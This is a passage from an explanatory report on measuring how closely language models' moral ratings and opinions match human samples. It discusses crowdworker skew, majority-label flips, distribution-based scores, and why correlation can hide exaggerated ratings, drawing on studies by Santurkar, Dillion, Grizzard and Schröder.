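Machidon and colleagues also asked for reasons, and found that models and people can give the same label for different reasons. In one item, someone refuses to pay a road toll because the car is stolen. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the items about duties, annotators chose "irrelevant" 38% of the time, and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. These shares are also levels, and the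 annotators' share again comes from five people.

Researchers also still use older crowdworker judgments. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) builds its human reference from 251,334 single-annotator judgments in Social-Chemistry-101, a crowdsourced collection. Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts, learned from 1.75 million judgments, mostly from educated US crowdworkers, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Using this many judgments leaves one person's odd answers with little effect, but it doesn't remove a leaning that most of the annotators share.

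### How close to 50% a label must be to flip

A majority label changes only if workers and the public are on opposite sides of 50%. If workers approve of every item 16 points more often than the public does, the label changes only for items that 50% to 66% of workers approve of.

In the earlier worked example, where the sample is 75% liberal and the population is 50% liberal, the sample's approval rate differs from the population's by a quarter of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Approval of 60% among workers would therefore fall below 50% in the public only if approval were more than 40 points higher among liberals than among conservatives.

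| Workers who approve | Gap between liberals and conservatives needed to flip the label |
|---|---|
| 52% | more than 8 points |
| 55% | more than 20 points |
| 60% | more than 40 points |
| 70% | more than 80 points |
| 75% or more | no gap is large enough |

If 95% of workers approve of something, at least 90% of the public must approve too, even if every worker who disapproves is a conservative. This assumes that the sample is skewed only by politics and that liberal and conservative workers are typical of their groups. Near-unanimous items are therefore reliable with almost any sample.

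When a model is scored on whether it agrees with the majority, the size of the gap between two samples matters less than whether the gap crosses 50%. On the policy questions that Berinsky's team asked, workers and the web panel differed by 15 points on banning gay marriage, but most people in both samples opposed a ban. Workers differed from the face-to-face survey by only three points on universal health care, but support was 48% in one and 51% in the other, so the majority answer changes. Chance could easily explain a three-point difference, which is another reason not to score a model on such a question.

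Filtering by agreement, as ETHICS does, removes most of the items at risk, but which items pass also depends on the sample. Suppose all liberals and 20% of conservatives approve of something. In the sample that is three-quarters liberal, 80% (four in five) approve, compared with 60% of the public. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected a separate set of contested stories, on which agreement was between 40% and 60%, so the same item could be clear among workers and contested among the public. The label would still be right, but an evaluator would mark a model's uncertain answer as wrong.

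A benchmark with only safe items no longer separates good models from one another, because capable models get most of the items right. Contested items separate them better, but their labels depend on who answered. One remedy is to report scores by level of human agreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares models' verdicts on moral dilemmas with people's, sorts its dilemmas this way.

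### Shares of people who give each answer

A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people approve. Other evaluations compare the whole spread of answers, so a model can lose points even when it agrees with the majority.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by Pew Research Center. The respondents belonged to Pew's American Trends Panel, a probability panel, and survey weights corrected for remaining imbalances. For each question, the team measured the probability a model gave to each option and compared these probabilities with the shares of people who chose it:

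alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, excluding refusals. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that turns one set of shares into the other, with each share multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and a model always gives the next option, W is 1 and the alignment is 0.67. If the model always gives the option at the opposite end, W is 3 and the alignment is 0.

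With two options, W is the difference in shares. Model A from the opening example would score 0.98 against the workers and 0.82 against the public, so the score includes the full sampling error.

Over many questions some of that error cancels, because workers score above the public on some questions and below it on others. It doesn't cancel if a model's answers consistently differ from the public's in the same direction as the workers' answers. Santurkar and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback tended to match liberal, educated, well-off and less religious people better than other groups, while models without such training were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes. These better-matched groups for the feedback-trained models resemble the crowdworkers whose feedback OpenAI described using for InstructGPT, a forerunner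 of ChatGPT. Almost none of those workers were over 65. The data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public, so the cause is uncertain. But if crowdworkers shape a model's answers and similar crowdworkers are then used as the human reference sample, the model will seem more representative of people than it is.

The study's scores for separate political groups show that choosing different people can change how real models rank, though these models are all several generations old now.

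| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.785 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.688 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

Text-ada-001 scores 0.041 higher than text-davinci-003 on agreement with very conservative people, but 0.023 lower on agreement with very liberal people. The order of the two AI21 models also reverses between these groups. No ordinary crowdworker sample is as politically skewed as either group, so a realistic skew would change the scores less. But the two OpenAI models are only 0.001 apart on agreement with moderates, so even a small skew could determine which ranks higher.

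Text-davinci-003 also typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. A model that always approved would score 0.68 against the workers in the opening example and 0.52 against the public, because the workers are less divided. Models that give one confident answer will tend to score better when they are tested against a sample of people who resemble one another.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the model's shares. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities behind a model's own answer from the percentages it gives when asked to estimate how a group would answer. The stated percentages were closer in shape to the distribution of human opinion. A high score based on stated percentages is evidence that a model can describe a group's opinions, but not that it shares them.

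The broadest recent benchmark of this type uses stated percentages for chat models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including Moral Machine choices, and tested 45 models. Eight of the datasets used representative sampling. Others came from website visitors or Mechanical Turk workers. The score is:

S = 100 × (1 − distance between model and people / distance between an even split and people)

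For a question with two options, each distance is again the difference in shares. The distance in the denominator is an average over the whole dataset, because it would be zero for any question on which people split evenly. A model that predicts people's answers perfectly scores 100, and one that always predicts an even split scores about 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Dividing by that average magnifies sampling error. If people's answers in a dataset are on average 20 points from an even split, model A scores 90 against the workers and 10 against the public, so the 16-point difference between the samples becomes 80 points on the new scale.

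However, Hu and colleagues tell each model whose answers to predict, for example those of US-based Mechanical Turk workers. The workers' answers are therefore the right ones to score the model against, even if the workers differ from the public. The sample is a problem only if a reader takes the score as a measure of how well the model predicts the public's answers.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares ten models' answers with those of each participant in a European survey, then averages the results within groups. It uses each model's most frequent answer, so on a yes-or-no question, a model that answers yes scores the share of people who answered yes. A model therefore scores highest by giving the majority answer. If the sample overstates the share of yes answers by 16 points, models that answer yes score 16 points too high and models that answer no score 16 points too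 low.

### Moral questionnaires

Researchers now also give models standard questionnaires that psychologists wrote about moral values. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), many of these tests draw on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and (in later versions) liberty. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give the foundations more equal weight.

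Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 one-sentence stories, such as one about a girl who takes the car after her father has forbidden it. The models rated how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4. Kirgis subtracted the average human rating of each story from the model's rating, then averaged the differences for each moral foundation. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Larger and more capable models were generally further from the human averages.

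The human ratings came from a 2015 study by Scott Clifford and colleagues. Kirgis calls their sample nationally representative, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which uses the same stories, describes it as a national online panel, so its members may have been volunteers. Kirgis acknowledges that one human sample is not enough to support strong conclusions.

A skewed sample affects only some of these findings. Suppose the public would rate sanctity violations at 2.6 on average, but a sample with too few religious people rates them at 2.2. Suppose also that a small model gives 2.4 and a large one 2.1.

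| | Rating | Difference from the public (2.6) | Difference from the sample (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Large model | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The large model is 0.3 below the small one whichever human sample is used, because the human average cancels when one model is subtracted from the other. For the same reason, Kirgis's finding that models from different companies differ from one another doesn't depend on the sample. But the large model is further from the public's average than the small one is, and closer to the skewed sample's, so the claim that models drift away from people as they improve does depend on which sample is used.

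The models' liberal slant is probably larger than Kirgis measured if Clifford's participants were more liberal or less religious than the public, and smaller if they were more conservative.

Other human baselines are much smaller. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) surveyed 52 people and reports that three models scored higher than those people on fairness and liberty. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point on the study's scale of 0 to 5, an average of 52 people has a margin of error of almost 0.3 points, not counting any error from an unrepresentative sample. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave four models a questionnaire in eight languages and compared them with 100 people for each of six languages. Each model answered 100 times per language, which makes the model's average precise but doesn't reduce the error in the human average.

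Researchers can answer some questions about a model's values without comparing its answers to a human average. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests whether GPT-5.2 and four other models rank values transitively. A model that ranks care above loyalty and loyalty above sanctity should also rank care above sanctity.

### The same models scored against two samples

No published study appears to have tested the reversal directly by scoring the same models on the same moral questions against both a crowdworker sample and a population sample. SimBench contains both kinds of sample, but they answered different questions, so a difference in scores could come from the questions rather than the samples.

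The closest comparison is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a study of which chatbots people prefer. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who all work at Prolific, used the platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once and chose the better one. The researchers ranked 28 models, weighting the results to match the census, and estimated separate rankings by age, ethnicity and politics.

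Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A sample as young as Mechanical Turk's would have ranked it too high. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the overall ranking by a clear margin and also came first among older people in both countries.

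Some of this movement is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. The older participants were also all Prolific members, so they may not be typical of their age group. Preferences in a chat are also not moral judgments. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties.

Other researchers have corrected the human sample used to train a model rather than the one used to score it. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) found that models predicting whether posts were offensive performed worse when trained on labels from an unrepresentative pool of annotators, and that weighting the annotators to match the population made the models' probabilities more accurate. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects or weights the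 people whose preferences train a chatbot so that they match demographic targets. Both studies suggest that the make-up of the human sample matters, but neither shows whether correcting it would change a ranking of existing models.

A first rescoring would take little work because some questions already have answers from both kinds of sample. In Berinsky's surveys, 64% of workers and 80% of people interviewed face to face supported a drug benefit for seniors. A model that supported it 65% of the time would rank above one at 78% when compared with the workers, but below it when compared with the face-to-face sample. Those opinions are more than 15 years old, so rescoring would test how easily rankings change but wouldn't show which current model is closest to the public.

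## Correlation and absolute agreement between model and human ratings

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of language models' ethics mostly test whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. When people rate scenarios on a scale, researchers often report a model's agreement with them as a single correlation. But a model's ratings can correlate almost perfectly with people's ratings and still differ from them on every scenario. A different human sample might change the correlation, depending on how the two samples differ.

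### Three measures of agreement

Let x be people's average rating of a scenario and y the model's rating. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of these ratings over all n scenarios. Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, is:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²)

The correlation r depends only on how far each rating is from the average of its own set. Suppose we replace every model rating y with a + by, where b is positive. The model's average becomes a + bȳ, so a cancels out of every distance and each distance is multiplied by b. The numerator and denominator of r are both multiplied by b, so r stays the same. Adding a constant to either set of ratings, or multiplying it by a positive number, therefore doesn't change the correlation.

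The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two ratings:

mean absolute error = Σ |x − y| / n

Lin's concordance coefficient is a relative of the correlation that does fall when the values differ:

concordance = 2s(xy) / (s²(x) + s²(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s(xy) is the covariance of the two sets of ratings, and s²(x) and s²(y) are their variances. The coefficient equals r if the two sets have the same average and spread, and otherwise is closer to zero. It reaches 1 only if the model's rating exactly matches the human rating for every scenario.

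Suppose crowdworkers rate how wrong five acts are on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model rates the same acts 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7. The table compares the model's ratings with the crowdworkers' averages and with three hypothetical sets of ratings from the public.

| Human reference sample | Average ratings | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
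|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Public, every act 0.5 higher | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| Public, first two acts 1.25 higher | 3.25, 4.25, 4, 5, 6 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Public, first two acts 2 higher | 4, 5, 4, 5, 6 | 0.76 | 1.4 | 0.42 |

The model and the workers both give an average rating of 4, so the model is neither too harsh nor too lenient overall. Its mean absolute error of 0.6 comes entirely from exaggeration, since it puts 1.5 points between acts that the workers put 1 point apart. The correlation of 1 does not reflect this exaggeration. If the public rates every act half a point higher than the workers do, the correlation between the model's ratings and the public's is still 1, but the mean absolute error rises to 0.7.

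In the third row, the public is again half a point harsher on average, but the whole difference comes from two acts. These might be working on a holy day and having sex before marriage, which a more religious public could judge more severely. The correlation drops only to 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent, even though the model's ratings of those two acts are 2.25 and 1.75 points too low.

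A skew of this kind can also change which model looks better. If a second model rates the five acts 3, 4, 3, 4 and 5, its ratings correlate at 0.76 with the workers' ratings and at 1 with those of the public in the last row. The first model has these two correlations the other way round. A uniform skew cannot reverse the two models' order by correlation, but it can reverse their order by mean absolute error.

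### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. The scenarios came from five published psychology papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* reports that each prompt included four example scenarios from a separate set of 16.

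In one of the five datasets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for both genders and all age groups. Dillion's team also checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios. They called the result just one anecdote and listed cases where the model and people disagreed. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

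One reason for such a high correlation is that most people see a large difference between a cruel act and a kind one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reused 30 of the scenarios and published people's average rating of each, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The 16 good deeds all averaged between 2.4 and 3.4, and the 14 bad ones between −3.5 and −2.0. If a rater gave every good deed 4 and every bad deed −4, those ratings would correlate with these averages at 0.99, even though they would treat whipping a pony as just as bad as shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage.

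GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, also had a correlation of 0.99 with human ratings on these 30 scenarios. Based on the published averages, its mean absolute error was 0.9 points, and its rating was more extreme than people's in 29 of the 30 scenarios. The concordance coefficient is still high, at about 0.96, because, like the correlation, it measures errors relative to the spread of the ratings, which is very wide here. The mean absolute error is easier to interpret because it is in points on the scale.

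### The case against relying on correlation

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues made the general argument in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (2025). According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared ratings from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003 with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Text-davinci-003 is the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion's team had used.

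Both models' ratings correlated highly with human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine different ratings across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

The number of distinct values is the weakest part of this evidence. An average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on a scale, even if each person answers in whole numbers, whereas a single answer from a model is usually a round number. One participant rating 60 situations would also use only a few values. Still, a model gave the same score to situations that people, on average, rated differently.

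The model's exaggeration is harder to dismiss, though careless answers from people could account for some of it. If a quarter of participants answered at random, an average that should be 3.8 would come out at about 2.9. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Schröder's 30 original scenarios were roughly 3.8 from zero, and people's were roughly 2.9. But Schröder and colleagues had already excluded the 26 of their 400 participants who failed an attention check, so another quarter were unlikely to be answering at random. Averaging also pulls human ratings towards zero, because a group averages 4 only if every member chooses 4.

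A skewed sample would not easily produce this pattern either. If the public rated every situation half a point higher than Grizzard's participants did, the models would be closer to people on the good deeds and further away on the bad ones, but their ratings would still be more spread out than people's. The figure of 52 out of 60 is less certain because it depends on the human level for each situation.

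Other critics objected to replacing participants at all. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Long, Laskowski and their co-authors (2024) argue that people are indispensable to moral psychology in several ways. As Schröder and colleagues summarize one of the arguments, even a model that nearly always matched people would need checking against human data, and a researcher who had those data could simply use them.

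### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

To test whether models notice changes in meaning, Schröder's team rewrote each of their 30 scenarios while keeping most of the words the same. For example, they changed a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners into one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, and traps for stray cats into traps for rats.

They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios. After the attention check, 374 people remained. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments. All four received the same instructions as the participants, including a warning that some behaviours might seem bizarre. The table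 gives each model's correlation with people and how far, on average, its rating of a scenario moved between the two wordings.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average movement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

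People's ratings changed about five times as much as GPT-4o-mini's and nearly twice as much as Centaur's. For the scenario about prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error across all the scenarios rose from 0.9 to 2.8 points.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded deeds correlated with people's ratings at 0.53, but the published averages suggest that this is not even a partial success. A rater who ignored the new wording, and kept giving 4 to the deeds that were originally good and −4 to those that were originally bad, would have done about as well, with a correlation of 0.52.

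This experiment depends less on the human sample than the correlations do. Because people were randomly assigned, the difference between their ratings of a scenario's two versions is an experimental effect. Prolific members may react more or less strongly than the public, but to resemble GPT-4o-mini, the public would have to react only a fifth as strongly as Prolific members and hardly distinguish between freeing the innocent and freeing the guilty. The gap between people and Centaur is smaller, so the size of the public's reaction would matter more in that comparison.

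### The 2026 reply

Dillion and a partly different team answered both criticisms in June 2026 in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 727 people through Connect, an online platform, to rate 72 scenarios from the 2023 study and 72 rewritten versions, which changed features such as the harm done or whether the person meant to do it. They call this sample nationally representative, and it matched the United States on age, gender and ethnicity, but its members had chosen to join the platform.

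The correlation between model and human ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. Correlations were slightly lower on the rewritten scenarios (0.89 to 0.95) than on the originals (0.97 to 0.98). This time the team also reported the mean squared error, the average squared difference between model and human ratings, which gives large errors more weight.

| Model | Mean squared error |
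|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.92 |

GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with people's ratings, so it would seem the best match if only correlations were reported. But the ratings from Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B were closer to people's actual ratings. Neither model's ratings were noticeably too high or too low on average, so GPT-5's larger error must come mostly from the spread of its ratings. It probably exaggerated the differences between scenarios, as the models in Grizzard's study did.

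Dillion and colleagues suggest that newer models may have overcome some of the problems Grizzard found, because the average ratings of GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen did not differ detectably from people's. But comparing averages can't detect exaggeration, since ratings that are too high for good deeds and too low for bad ones cancel out. On Schröder's 30 original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 0.16 and people's averaged 0.31, so the model would have looked almost unbiased even though its ratings were too extreme on 29 of them.

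Their other argument against Grizzard is better. They split their participants into two random halves 1,000 times. The halves' average ratings differed by 0.23 points per scenario on average, and the difference was significantly greater than zero in every split. Even people fail a test that requires identical ratings, so failing it is not evidence that a model agrees poorly with them. But the size of the models' errors still matters. A mean squared error of 1.00 corresponds to a typical error of about one point, and 0.57 to about three quarters of a point, both well above the 0.23-point gap between two halves of the human sample.

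Dillion's team argues that many of the new scenarios in Schröder's rewording experiment made little sense. One describes rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and another describes closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. Participants rated Schröder's scenarios as more confusing (2.70 on average) than the ones Dillion's team had rewritten (1.58), and disagreed more about how moral the acts were.

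Across the four models, the average error was 1.08 points larger on Schröder's reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for disagreement among participants reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% interval for the 0.44 estimate runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with confusion and disagreement explaining all of the gap or none of it. Dillion's team also acknowledge that disagreement can reflect real moral difficulty, in which case the adjustment hides part of the models' failure.

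Confusion also explains some individual results poorly. "Person X ran on the course during the marathon in order to win" is an ordinary sentence. People rated it 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90, almost the same as its rating for taking a shortcut to win.

On the scenarios that Dillion's team rewrote, the models' error was only 0.08 points larger than on the originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that the models can rate new scenarios about as well as familiar ones if the new ones make sense, but weaker evidence that their ratings shift as much as people's do when the meaning changes. If the rewriting moved people's ratings only a little, a model whose ratings didn't move at all would also make small errors. Comparing how far people's and models' ratings moved, as Schröder's team did, would test this directly.

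The newest model tested in these studies is an August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the dispute doesn't yet cover models released in 2026.

### Family values in 32 countries

Dillion's team also compared models with population samples, using the International Social Survey Programme's module on family and gender roles. The programme requires each country to draw a random sample of its adults, normally with at least 1,000 respondents. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B estimated the average answer to 36 questions in each of 32 countries.

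| Model | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Again the two measures favour different models. GPT-4.1 was better at telling which averages were higher, and Llama's estimates were closer in value.

The correlations are far below the 0.97 that GPT-5 reached on moral scenarios, but the models and questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that random samples reveal failures that online samples miss. Countries' average opinions on family life differ much less than people's ratings of a rescue and a murder, which leaves less variation for a model to predict.

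### Why the range of scenarios matters

A correlation across scenarios depends on differences between scenarios, such as the gap between people's average ratings of a theft and of a rescue. It therefore doesn't measure how high or low the ratings are overall, or the difference between experimental conditions. A skew in the sample is sure to leave the correlation unaffected only if it is the same on every scenario, and the gaps between crowdworkers and the public on Berinsky's policy questions varied widely.

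An irregular skew lowers the correlation more when the scenarios' average ratings span a narrower range. Suppose the gap between the workers' and the public's averages has a standard deviation of half a point across scenarios and is unrelated to the public's ratings. The table shows how well a model that copied the workers' averages exactly would then correlate with the public.

| Standard deviation of the public's averages | Correlation with the public |
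|---|---|
| 2.9 points | 0.99 |
| 1.3 points | 0.93 |
| 0.5 points | 0.71 |

The first two values are the spreads of average human ratings across Schröder's original and reworded scenarios. The third might describe a set of contested acts that most groups rate near the middle of the scale. When the scenarios include both cruel and kind acts, almost any human sample will give nearly the same correlation, which may be why Dillion's 2023 result held for both genders and all age groups. The choice of sample matters much more for contested acts.

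Comparing two versions of the same scenario gives better protection against differences in religiosity between samples, because religious people's harshness towards both versions cancels even if it applies to no other act in the study. It doesn't cancel if they are harsher about only one version. One of Schröder's pairs changes a false rumour that a colleague used to be a sex worker into a rumour that she used to be a teacher. People on Prolific rated the first −3.14 and the second −1.85. A more religious sample might think the sex-worker rumour more damaging and feel no differently about the teacher rumour, which would make the contrast larger in the public than on Prolific.
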